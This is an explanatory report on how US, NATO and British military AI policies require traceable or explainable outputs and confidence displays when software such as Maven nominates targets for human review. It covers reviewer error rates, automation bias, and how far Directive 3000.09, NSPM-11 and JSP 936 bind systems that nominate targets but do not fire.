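# Explainability and confidence-display requirements in military AI policy and guidance

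## How a person reviews a target nominated by a machine

Under explainability requirements in military AI policy, people should be able to understand how an AI system arrives at its outputs. American, NATO and British defence policies all include some version of the idea, using words such as "traceable", "understandable" and "explainable", and British guidance adds that models should report the uncertainty in their outputs. The stakes are highest when a machine nominates a target, which means proposing that a particular object, place or person be treated as one. The reviewer is the analyst, operator or commander who accepts or rejects the nomination.

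The best-documented software of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. The United States used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that every US combatant command held licences for the system by early 2026. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all of its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

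### From sensor to commander

The sequence starts with data from drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. According to CSIS, US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models, which are programs trained on labelled pictures, search the imagery for particular kinds of object, such as missile launchers, towed guns, radars or ships. When a model finds a match, a box and a label appear on the analyst's screen.

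A person then checks the match. Christopher Chabrier-Montijo, a targeting officer in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, describes the routine in the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. Analysts accept or reject each detection, and developers use those verdicts to improve the model. The staff then compare the accepted detections with three documents the commander has already approved: a list of high-payoff targets, a set of target selection standards and an attack guidance matrix. Detections then go to a "Target Workbench" inside Maven, where the staff rank them and send them to the artillery's command system. In a video quoted in Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death*, the Pentagon's AI chief showed how quickly a detection can be moved into the targeting workflow: "left click, right click, left click".

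For targets that planners choose days ahead, the route to a decision is longer. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the manual for targeting across the US services, lays it out roughly as follows:

1. Analysts open an electronic folder on a possible target and fill it until it meets a minimum standard of information.
2. The commander may ask the intelligence agencies to vet the target, which means checking that it is what the folder describes. Vetting is optional. The manual reserves it for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or a possible civilian use, and the agencies' answer does not restrict the commander's authority to strike.
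3. A validation board checks the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement.
4. Subordinate commands put validated targets forward for attack in a given period, and the joint force commander approves the final list.

(The manual uses the word "nomination" at both the first and the last of these steps, for something that people do. The machine's proposal comes earlier than either.)

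The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* distinguishes deliberate targeting, which is planned in advance, from dynamic targeting, which handles targets that turn up too late for the plan. It describes targeting as a command function that draws on intelligence staff, operators and military lawyers. Those people have 72 hours in the air planning cycle. They may have only minutes for a dynamic target, so more of the checking falls to the person at the screen.

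*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reconstructs one such case. In 2019 US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance was trained on the compound, but Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the human watchers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and tore the arm off a third, Barakat, who told the broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

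Reviewers may have little time even when no raid is in progress. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) found that the corps could run its targeting cell with about 20 people, while a comparable cell in the 2003 Iraq war had more than 2,000. It also found that army leaders wanted 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Spread evenly over 20 people, that is 72 seconds per decision. This is only a rough guide to how long anyone would have to read an explanation, because not all 20 would review nominations and the goal is for firing units in general.

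### What the screen can show

A reviewer might have five kinds of information to go on.

- A label: the name of what the model has found. In Maven a yellow box marks the object on live video.
- A confidence score: a number or word by which a system states how likely its own output is to be right. CSIS's description of the Maven screen covers boxes, labels, a fused map and ranked strike options but includes no confidence scores, which leaves open whether users see any. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call such estimates "often dubious", because a model can report a wrong classification with high confidence. (How well scores match the actual frequency of being right is a matter of calibration.)
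- An explanation: information about why the system gave this output, for instance a highlighted patch of the image.
- The underlying imagery and reports. These let the reviewer check the nomination against something the model did not produce.
- System status: whether the data feeds are current, and whether the system is working inside its operating domain, the conditions for which its makers designed and tested it.

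System status may be the hardest item on the list to supply. A model that learned to find tanks in European winter scenes can fail in a desert. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, the tools to detect such failures automatically, or to warn operators of them, mostly do not exist yet. Soldiers in the XVIII Airborne Corps told Probasco's team that they had themselves noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed. The developers then improved it.

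The older way of working also allowed errors. Planners who keep target lists in spreadsheets can end up with an outdated copy, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that a target since moved to the no-strike list may then stay on the plan. A single shared system prevents that particular mistake.

### Two errors, two rates

Officials stress that a person always decides. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it, commanders say*, retired Air Force general David Deptula says the standard that matters is whether commanders and operators keep "appropriate human judgment over the use of force". This standard establishes who decides but does not address how often that person catches a mistake.

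A nomination can be wrong in two ways. The model may misidentify the object, for example by labelling a lorry as a launcher, or it may correctly identify an object that the force may not or should not attack. If Barakat's account is true, Barisha was an error of the second kind. The vehicle was real but was wrongly judged to be an enemy's, so a more accurate detector would not have helped. Allies also define a valid target slightly differently. NATO's *AJP-3.9* defines a target broadly enough to include areas and groups of people, while the United States, in a reservation to that document, limits targets to entities or objects that perform a function for the threat.

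A reviewer can err by approving a wrong nomination or rejecting a correct one. The wrong-nomination rejection rate is the share of wrong nominations that reviewers reject, and higher is better. The false rejection rate is the share of correct nominations that they reject, and lower is better.

In a hypothetical example, a system nominates 1,000 targets, about an hour's work at the pace the army leaders wanted, and 100 of the nominations are wrong. Reviewers reject 30 of the wrong nominations and 45 of the 900 correct ones.

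| | Rejected | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Correct nominations | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 75 | 925 | 1,000 |

The reviewers rejected 30 of the 100 wrong nominations, a wrong-nomination rejection rate of 30%, and 45 of the 900 correct ones, a false rejection rate of 5%. Of the 925 targets they approved, 70 (7.6%) were wrong. Without review, 10% would have been wrong, so the reviewers helped, though less than readers might expect from the phrase "human in the loop".

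The 7.6% error share would matter to a civilian on the ground, but it is a poor measure of the review because it depends so heavily on the model. If only 20 of the 1,000 nominations were wrong, and the reviewers approved wrong and correct targets at the same rates as before, they would approve 14 wrong targets and 931 correct ones. The error share would fall to 1.5%, even though the reviewers would be no better at catching mistakes.

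Both rates are needed to judge a reviewer. Someone who decided every nomination by coin toss would reject half of the wrong ones, which is more than 30%, but also half of the correct ones. Of the 500 approved targets, 50 would be wrong, the same 10% as with no review.

Neither rate covers what the machine leaves out. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on explanations and decisions, gives the example of a system that tells friendly soldiers from enemies. Reliance on the answers "friendly" and "unknown" needs to be measured separately, because "unknown" does not guarantee anything about the soldier's identity.

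### Why trust and accuracy are the wrong measures

Researchers have often measured something else, commonly trust, which they usually assess with a questionnaire. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on the advice in the right cases. A person may rate a system highly just because it tends to agree with them.

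Another measure is overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, which 16 of the 22 experiments reported. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) likewise describes work that skips the separate errors and measures only whether person and machine together do better than the person alone. This approach is reasonable for some purposes but badly misleading when most nominations are correct. The reviewers in the example decide correctly 885 times out of 1,000 (30 right rejections and 855 right approvals), an accuracy of 88.5%, while a reviewer who approved everything unread would score 90%.

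In a second hypothetical case, the same reviewers get a new display that they like. They trust the system more and approve more of the sound nominations, so false rejections fall from 45 to 9 and accuracy rises to 92.1%. They still reject 30% of the wrong nominations and approve the same 70 wrong targets. Wrong targets fall from 7.6% to 7.3% of all approvals, but only because the total number of approvals has grown. A commander may well value the 36 extra targets, but the new display does not reduce the risk to people whom the machine has wrongly nominated.

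Those 70 cases are examples of overreliance, which means accepting a machine's output when it is wrong. Rejecting correct output is called under-reliance. Published figures need careful comparison because studies use different denominators. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of quiz teams with AI assistants, found that wrong advice misled teams in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right, and that teams missed 3.9% of their chances to gain from correct advice. The 1.7% is not comparable to the 70% in the example because it excludes every case where the team did not already have the right answer. A reviewer looking at a blurred shape on a video feed may well not have the right answer either.

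Automation bias is a tendency in people, while overreliance is an outcome. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define the bias as the tendency to over-rely on computer-generated solutions. They describe a variant in which officers who learned to double-check everything stop doing so because they assume the system has already done it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a critic of these systems, said in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that people are "prone to just accepting recommendations" without corroborating them. The strength of this tendency seems to depend on the task. The experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed suggest that people without expertise rely on AI more as the work gets harder, and that they are more careful when a mistake would have serious consequences for them relative to the effort of checking. Targeting is both difficult and grave, so its difficulty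 could increase reliance on AI while its gravity reduces it.

Overreliance can also have causes other than automation bias. A diligent reviewer will approve wrong nominations if the imagery is poor, time is short or there is no second source to consult, and a reminder not to trust the machine too much does little to help that reviewer.

Calculating either rate requires knowing the correct answers, which are seldom available in combat. The facts of a strike can stay in dispute for years, as at Barisha, and the number of US strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven's algorithms aided remains classified, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026). Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments, which have two drawbacks for this purpose. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used lay people or crowd workers. Twenty also had participants decide for themselves before seeing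 the AI's advice, whereas a Maven analyst first sees the image with the box already drawn on it.

An explainability or confidence-display requirement should change what the reviewer sees or does, and that change should raise the rate at which reviewers reject wrong nominations without a matching rise in the rate of false rejections. If a warning on the screen raised both rates in the example by 20 percentage points, reviewers would stop 20 more wrong strikes but also reject 180 more correct nominations, and a commander under pressure would probably have the warning switched off.

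## The American, NATO and British documents and how binding they are

Requirements for explainable or traceable military AI come mostly from internal policy. Defence ministries have issued them as orders to their own staff, and NATO's members have promised one another to follow them. An official who ignores such a policy answers to superiors, auditors and legislators. Courts usually get involved only if the same conduct also breaks a law, such as the law of war.

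### The American principles and the plan to apply them

The US Secretary of Defense adopted five AI ethical principles on 21 February 2020. An advisory panel, the Defense Innovation Board, had proposed them the year before. They commit the department to AI that is:

- responsible: personnel use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for how they develop and use the AI;
- equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias;
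- traceable: the relevant people have an appropriate understanding of the technology and of the methods and data behind it;
- reliable: each system has well-defined uses, and testers check it within those uses throughout its life;
- governable: people can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The principles cover all of the department's AI, but they contain no test for compliance and no penalty. They also rely heavily on the word "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that a 2018 US government paper on human judgment in weapons called it "a flexible term", because the right level of judgment differs between weapons, operations and functions. The principle does not specify how much an analyst must understand about a target detector.

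*Artificial Intelligence*, an audit that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) sent to Congress in October 2026, traces what followed. The Deputy Secretary of Defense reaffirmed the principles in May 2021 and named six priority areas for putting them into practice, under the label "Responsible AI". The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway of 2022 divided those areas into 64 lines of effort and assigned each to an office. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) issues guidance and oversees the programme. The armed services and defence agencies carry out much of the work and must find the people and money for it themselves.

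According to GAO, the department expects Responsible AI to speed up adoption by fostering trust and accuracy and overcoming hesitancy. It did not write the Pathway mainly to prevent mistakes. Although greater accuracy would help everyone, more trust can increase approvals without preventing any wrong strikes.

Implementation has been patchy. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort were still incomplete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog summary of the GAO audit. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still had no charter when GAO reported. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, adds that the oversight office had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps told the auditors that Responsible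 AI tools were not available on classified systems, where much targeting work takes place.

Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, reports that officials said some projects with AI capabilities, including weapons, also depart from the guidelines. GAO surveyed only 10 uses of AI, one from each of 10 parts of the department and including target recognition, so the survey does not show how common such departures are. GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing. It can publish findings and make recommendations, but it cannot halt a project that ignores the principles.

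### Directive 3000.09 and its waiver

Directive 3000.09 has more force for the weapons it covers. The Pentagon first issued it in November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists reported that its stated aim was to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The latest public text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved on 25 January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented it, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon. The 2023 text did add a requirement that AI in these weapons be consistent with the Pathway and with all five AI principles, which had not existed in 2012.

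The directive binds every part of the department, from the Secretary's office to the combatant commands, whenever they design, buy, test or use autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons. It excludes systems that are not weapons, so whether it covers software that only nominates targets depends on what counts as a weapon system.

The directive's definition of "failure" comes close to the two error rates that matter for a reviewer. Failure can result from human error, faulty interaction between person and machine, bad code or enemy decoys. Minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission. The Department of Defense adds that it does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets, which rules out avoiding wrong strikes by rejecting everything. The directive does not quantify "acceptable" or set a rate that reviewers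 have to reach.

The directive's strongest safeguard is a senior review for autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further operator action once activated. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development begins and again before forces receive it. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering must also approve its development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment must also approve its fielding.

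At the development stage these officials verify, among other things, that plans exist to keep any AI consistent with the principles. At the fielding stage they verify that its use will be consistent with them, that trained operators can readily understand the interface, and that the legal review is complete. The weapon cannot proceed without their approval. This is the clearest provision in the American documents for officials outside a programme to stop a weapon because its operators would not understand it.

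Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review. They include semi-autonomous weapons, which are intended to engage only targets an operator has selected, and certain operator-supervised defensive systems, such as those that protect a ship or base against a mass of incoming missiles. A weapon that fires only after a reviewer has accepted each nominated target will usually count as semi-autonomous. It must still meet the requirements for understandable interfaces and explainable technology, but its own military service checks this through the ordinary process for buying and testing weapons.

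The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive a required senior review in cases of "urgent military need" if any one of four officials asks. Those four would otherwise conduct the review, so one reviewer could request that a weapon go ahead without the others' approval. The directive does not define urgent military need or set a time limit on waivers.

The waiver covers only the senior approvals and the checks that go with them. The duties to test the weapon, make its interface understandable and follow the AI principles appear elsewhere in the directive and still apply. Under a waiver, however, three senior officials no longer have to confirm that the programme has met these duties. Without that confirmation, the duties could lose most of their practical force in a hurried programme.

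Outsiders can seldom tell whether any of this has happened. In 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Congress has given itself a better view, and the Congressional Research Service lists three laws that provide it:

- The defence act for 2024 requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, with reasons.
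- The act for 2025 requires a yearly report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
- The act for 2026 requires notice to Congress of any waiver.

These duties to inform don't give the committees a veto, but a Deputy Secretary who signs a waiver now has to expect questions about it.

### What allies have promised through NATO

NATO's defence ministers adopted the alliance's first AI strategy in October 2021. It contains six Principles of Responsible Use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The list resembles the American one, with lawfulness added and explainability named explicitly. A revised strategy in July 2024 kept the six principles and put more emphasis on testing and on newer technology such as generative AI.

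The strategy commits the allies and NATO to follow its principles in the AI applications they develop or consider for deployment. This commitment is political and does not amend the alliance's treaty or change members' existing national and international obligations. Each government decides how to carry it out and can do so entirely through its own policies. NATO has no inspectors who could demand to see a member's targeting software and no court that could hear a complaint about it.

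Members keep the same freedom in other NATO texts. The United States, for example, has a reservation to the alliance's targeting doctrine. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US State Department issued in November 2023, is a similar promise on a wider scale. A year later, 58 states had endorsed it, by the Congressional Research Service's count.

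Pressure to keep the NATO promise comes mainly from the allies' need to fight together. A British commander who receives a target nomination from an American system has good reason to ask how the Americans tested the system, whatever either government has signed. NATO has more leverage when it buys software for its own headquarters, as it did in 2025 with a version of Maven, because it can write the principles into the contract and refuse a product that does not meet them.

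### The British policy and its directive

Britain has one document that states its principles and another that turns them into instructions. The UK Ministry of Defence published the first, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, in June 2022 with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, after more than 18 months of consultation with over 100 experts. Its five principles are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The principle of understanding bears most directly on what a reviewer can learn about a machine's output.

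Like the Pentagon, the ministry wanted to encourage adoption, with an approach that would "enable – rather than constrain" the use of AI. It warned that mishandling the risks could lose it public consent. The principles apply from the back office through decision support to the battlefield, so they cover advisory software as well as weapons. A senior civil servant, the Second Permanent Secretary, oversees the ethical framework, and each of the ministry's main budget-holding organisations has an officer who is accountable for applying it.

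The policy applies alongside existing legal obligations. Britain must review new weapons, and new means and methods of warfare, under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. A targeting system that could not be used lawfully would fail that review even if its outputs were perfectly explainable, and a lawful system can still fall short of the policy's principles.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, gives detailed instructions. A joint service publication (JSP) is a rulebook for the whole ministry and the armed forces. Part 1, the directive, reached version 1.1 in November 2024. It applies to every defence project that includes AI and is written for the ministry staff who develop or use such systems. It affects suppliers through the contracts those staff write.

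The verb in each JSP 936 provision determines how binding it is, and so can determine whether a British targeting system has to show its reviewers a confidence score. "Must" marks a compulsory requirement, and a team that leaves one out has broken the directive. "Should" marks recommended good practice, which staff ought to consider and apply as far as the context allows, so a team that considers it and decides against it for good reason has still complied.

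Even the JSP's compulsory requirements are less strict than they appear. The cover note describes the JSP as in many ways "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the tools and frameworks it relies on are still in development. Teams that cannot yet meet a requirement "should understand the risk and plan a route to compliance". If "should" has its defined meaning there, even the plan is only recommended. The note sets no deadline for compliance and says nobody expects everything to be in place overnight.

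The directive, JSP 936, also has a clause on tailoring, which means fitting a general requirement to the nature and risk of a particular project. This is sensible, since a tool that sorts invoices does not need the safeguards of one that finds missile launchers. But two project teams can both claim to follow JSP 936 after doing rather different things, so a commander would need to know what each had adjusted before reading much into the claim.

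Under the American Directive 3000.09, a named official can waive a review in a single decision, and Congress is told. Under the British JSP 936, a project can fall short by degrees, as staff set aside a "should" or have yet to meet a "must", and there may be no point at which a minister learns of the shortfall. However, JSP 936 covers all AI in defence, including advisory software, while the American review applies only to autonomous weapons.

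Outsiders cannot easily check compliance. The ministry declined to list systems that comply or fail to comply, reasoning that compliance depends on how a system does its job rather than what the job is. In the published text, it replaced direct references to some other rules with the phrase "extant internal policy". It planned to develop Part 2, which holds guidance and best practice, during 2024. It gave preliminary versions only to staff, including a template for describing a model and a set of questions for assessors. Part 2 was still not public when last reported.

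### The changes of 2026

In January 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth issued the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. (The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025.) The strategy puts the department on what GAO calls a wartime footing and aims for an "AI first" force. It keeps the phrase "Responsible AI" but expands its meaning to include using models free from suppliers' usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. It also makes a model's objectivity a primary criterion for buying it.

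Neither addition concerns what a reviewer can see or understand. GAO does not report that the strategy withdrew the 2020 principles, and in October GAO still defined Responsible AI as the approach that puts those principles into effect. But the label now covers two separate ideas, so an official who asks whether a system is "responsible" may get an answer about its licence terms.

The department has acted on the newer idea. On 9 January, Hegseth instructed it to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The department responded in February and March with what the association calls unprecedented coercive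 actions.

On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) describes it as ordering a sweeping revision of Biden-era guardrails. The memorandum rescinds National Security Memorandum-25, President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, and its accompanying guidance. It binds the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies, but gives outside parties no right to enforce it.

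The memorandum left Directive 3000.09 unchanged but ordered the Secretary to update it within 90 days, a deadline that passed on 3 September, and to review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. A weapon that takes several years to develop could therefore undergo its first and second senior reviews under different versions of the directive.

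The new text must be consistent with the memorandum's policy, which uses different terms from those used in 2020. The table pairs each of the five principles, as the 2023 directive repeats them, with the nearest provision in the memorandum.

| Principle in the 2023 directive | Nearest provision in the June 2026 memorandum |
|---|---|
| Responsible | Commanders and agency heads remain responsible and accountable |
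| Equitable | AI must not embed ideological bias |
| Traceable | None |
| Reliable | AI must be reliable and robust, and agencies must test it |
| Governable | AI must be steerable and controllable |

The words "traceable", "explainable" and "transparent" do not appear in the memorandum. The closest idea is controllability, which the White House defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. Someone can monitor outcomes without knowing what produced them. A detector that showed an analyst a box and a label, without a reason or a confidence score, could satisfy every definition in the memorandum as long as it performed well and people could correct it.

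The memorandum's silence does not repeal earlier policy. The memorandum also requires AI to operate in accordance with existing government policies and guidance, which for the Pentagon still include the principle of traceability. A new directive could keep the 2023 wording on explainable technology without contradicting anything the President signed. It could also drop that wording, since nothing in the memorandum requires it.

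Unlike the 2020 principles, the memorandum includes a penalty. Agencies are to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly violate its policies. Those policies cover reliability and control, and they bar suppliers from retaining the ability to disable a system that troops depend on. They do not cover explainability, so unexplainable outputs are not grounds for termination under the memorandum.

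### What is in force in December 2026

| Document | Latest public text | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US AI ethical principles | February 2020 | In force |
| US Responsible AI Pathway | 2022 | In force, partly carried out |
| Directive 3000.09 | January 2023 | Replacement overdue or unpublished |
| Pentagon AI strategy | January 2026 | In force |
| NSPM-11 | June 2026 | In force |
| NATO principles | October 2021, kept in the July 2024 strategy | Standing political commitment |
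| *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* | June 2022 | In force |
| JSP 936, Part 1 | Version 1.1, November 2024 | In force, review due |
| JSP 936, Part 2 | None | Apparently still unpublished |

The status of Directive 3000.09 is the least certain. No reissued text appears to have been published by early December, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have finished a text without releasing it. The public may not learn which, because the legally required notice of changes goes to the defence committees. The memorandum also called for a classified annex and a separate policy on governing AI in national security systems, both within the same 90 days, so some of the new rules may never be made public. For now, people outside government can judge a weapon only against the directive's 2023 wording.

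The UK Ministry of Defence undertook to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review of version 1.1 was due in November 2026. The ministry appears not to have published a newer version, but a review doesn't have to produce one, and the 2024 text stays in force until the ministry replaces it.

Congress could change the American position more firmly than any of these revisions do. The Arms Control Association reported that a Senate panel approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026. If such rules became law, the Pentagon could not rewrite them every year, and a Deputy Secretary could waive them only if the statute allowed it.

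## Whether the rules cover software that nominates targets but does not fire

Directive 3000.09 contains the most specific American wording on explainable technology and understandable screens, but it applies only to weapon systems. The 2023 text probably does not cover the Maven Smart System, although it would cover a weapon that carried the same target-finding software.

### How the directive draws the line

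The Department of Defense directive covers the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Paragraph 1.1.b lists seven exclusions. Most, such as those for mines and unguided munitions, have nothing to do with nominating targets, but the second excludes unarmed platforms and the seventh excludes autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems".

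The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system lists functions that a weapon system may perform and still count as semi-autonomous. These include using autonomy to identify potential targets, cue them to operators or prioritise targets already selected, as long as an operator keeps control over which targets to engage. Much of what Maven does fits this description, which seems to suggest that the definition covers it, but performing these functions does not by itself make software a weapon system.

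Whether the directive covers software that nominates targets but does not fire depends on the term "weapon system", which the directive leaves to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms. The dictionary has long defined it as one or more weapons together with the related equipment, services and personnel that make them self-sufficient. The definition requires at least one weapon, but "related equipment" could be read very broadly.

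### Maven as a separate platform

On a plain reading, the directive does not cover Maven, which is a digital map and a set of targeting tools and cannot apply force. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original 2012 directive, reads the newer text's reference to "armed platforms" as confirming that the rules do not apply to, for example, an unarmed surveillance drone (*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, 2023). It would be odd if the directive excluded the drone but covered the software that analysed its video on the ground.

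Several of the directive's requirements also make little sense for software that does not fire, such as Maven. For example, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must end the engagement or ask the operator for more input, but Maven does not carry out engagements.

There is still a reasonable case that the rules cover such software. Staff in the XVIII Airborne Corps send targets from Maven's workbench to the artillery's command system, so the detector, the analyst's screen and the gun could count as one weapon system spread over several machines. The department's plans give this reading some support. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) describes a memo in which Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a "program of record" with stable funding. The memo makes AI-enabled decision-making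 central to an effort to link sensors with "shooters". Tightening that link makes it harder to argue that the software and the gun are separate systems.

The directive's purpose also supports covering software that only nominates targets. The directive aims to prevent unintended engagements, and a hurried analyst who approves a wrong nomination could cause one.

This argument has no obvious limit, since a satellite image or an outdated spreadsheet can also lead to an unintended engagement. If everything that informs a strike is part of the weapon system, the seventh exclusion applies to very little. On the text alone, the case against coverage is stronger. The department could still choose to treat Maven as part of a weapon system, though outsiders might never learn that it had.

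Even if the directive covered Maven, its interface requirements might not apply to the intelligence analysts who accept or reject detections far from the weapon. Those requirements are written for "trained operators", and the directive defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. The explainability requirement is broader, since it calls for technology that "relevant personnel" can understand.

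Generative AI fits the definition even less well. Developments Today's *AI in the Kill Chain* reports an unnamed official's account of conversational systems that rank a list of potential targets and make recommendations, taking into account factors such as aircraft locations. People then review the results. The directive lists prioritising targets as a semi-autonomous function, but a conversational program working from a list is less directly connected to any weapon than Maven's detectors are.

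### The same function inside a weapon

Suppose instead that an armed drone carries the detection model. The model draws boxes around vehicles, the operator picks one, and the drone fires only at that vehicle. This is close to a textbook semi-autonomous weapon system, and the directive covers it.

The arguments against coverage are weak here. The definition depends on what the weapon system does, regardless of who supplied the part that does it. This answers a supplier who might say that the detection model is a separate product, sold under its own contract, and that software alone is not a weapon system. A better objection is that the directive excludes munitions that an operator guides manually and gives laser-guided ones as an example. That exclusion covers the missile, but the directive's stated purpose extends to autonomous functions in armed platforms, including remotely operated ones,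 so the drone and its detector would probably still be covered.

Because the directive covers the drone, the drone must use explainable technology and have a screen that makes clear what the operator must do and what the system will do. The service must also test the weapon under realistic conditions and certify that operators have been trained. A Maven analyst cannot demand any of this under the directive.

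As a semi-autonomous weapon, the drone would be exempt from senior review. If it also had a mode in which it fired unless the operator stopped it, it would count as autonomous and lose that exemption, though another exemption might still apply.

| | Separate targeting platform | Same software in an armed drone |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 applies | Probably not | Yes |
| Directive requires explainable technology and an understandable interface | Probably not | Yes |
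| Directive requires realistic testing | Probably not | Yes |
| Senior review | No | Only if the drone has an autonomous mode that is not exempt |
| AI ethical principles apply | Yes | Yes |

The same model could therefore make the same mistake on a weapon operator's screen and on a targeting analyst's, but the directive would protect only the operator. This distinction is hard to justify by risk, because a drone operator handles one weapon at a time, while a targeting cell may send nominations to many. Its best defence is that a directive covering all software with some influence on a strike would be very hard to administer.

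The directive also does not require anyone to document the initial judgment that a product is not a weapon system, which is the judgment that matters for Maven. Since 2023 it has called for purchasing rules that cover only weapon systems, under which a programme must document why its weapon does not need senior review. Scharre compares this to adding a box for programmes to check, so that no weapon is missed.

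The department must now send the defence committees an unclassified notice within 30 days of waiving the directive, stating its reasons and the expected duration (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). Software outside the directive doesn't need a waiver, so Congress gets no such notice about it either.

### Rules that apply with or without a weapon

The Pentagon's AI ethical principles are not limited to weapons, so they apply to Maven whether or not the directive does. Under the traceability principle, "relevant personnel" should understand the technology, and it would be hard to exclude the analysts who accept or reject Maven's detections from that group. But the directive's more concrete duties do not apply to Maven.

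Section 1533 of the defence act for 2026 may help to fill the gap. It requires the department to build a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the framework must cover performance, testing, documentation and compliance with ethical principles. The framework is due by June 2027, and the department must assess all of its major AI systems by January 2028.

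A system counts as major if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, unless it serves only research, development or testing. Maven, which every combatant command uses, almost certainly qualifies. The test ignores whether software is part of a weapon, so Maven does not have to be part of one to qualify, but a specialised targeting tool with 40 users would fall below the threshold. Congress also set no performance thresholds, so an assessment under the framework could cover Maven's detectors thoroughly without measuring how often analysts reject wrong nominations.

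Britain largely avoids the problem because JSP 936 lists decision-support tools and object-recognition software for surveillance as examples of what it covers. A British equivalent of Maven would fit both descriptions, and its project team could not escape the directive by showing that the software is not a weapon. The team could still tailor the requirements, however, so a reviewer might not see an explanation or a confidence score.

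NATO's principles also apply to AI applications in general. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares the allies' standards for human involvement. NATO calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and JSP 936 calls for "appropriate human oversight". The US Directive 3000.09 requires weapon systems to be designed for "appropriate levels of human judgment". The wording is similar, but only the American requirement is limited to weapon systems.

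### Bills to change the scope

Members of Congress tried to change the American position in 2026 through the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 4 June by 44 votes to 12, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. That version would instruct the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 to address AI used in planning and target selection, and to require verification by means other than AI.

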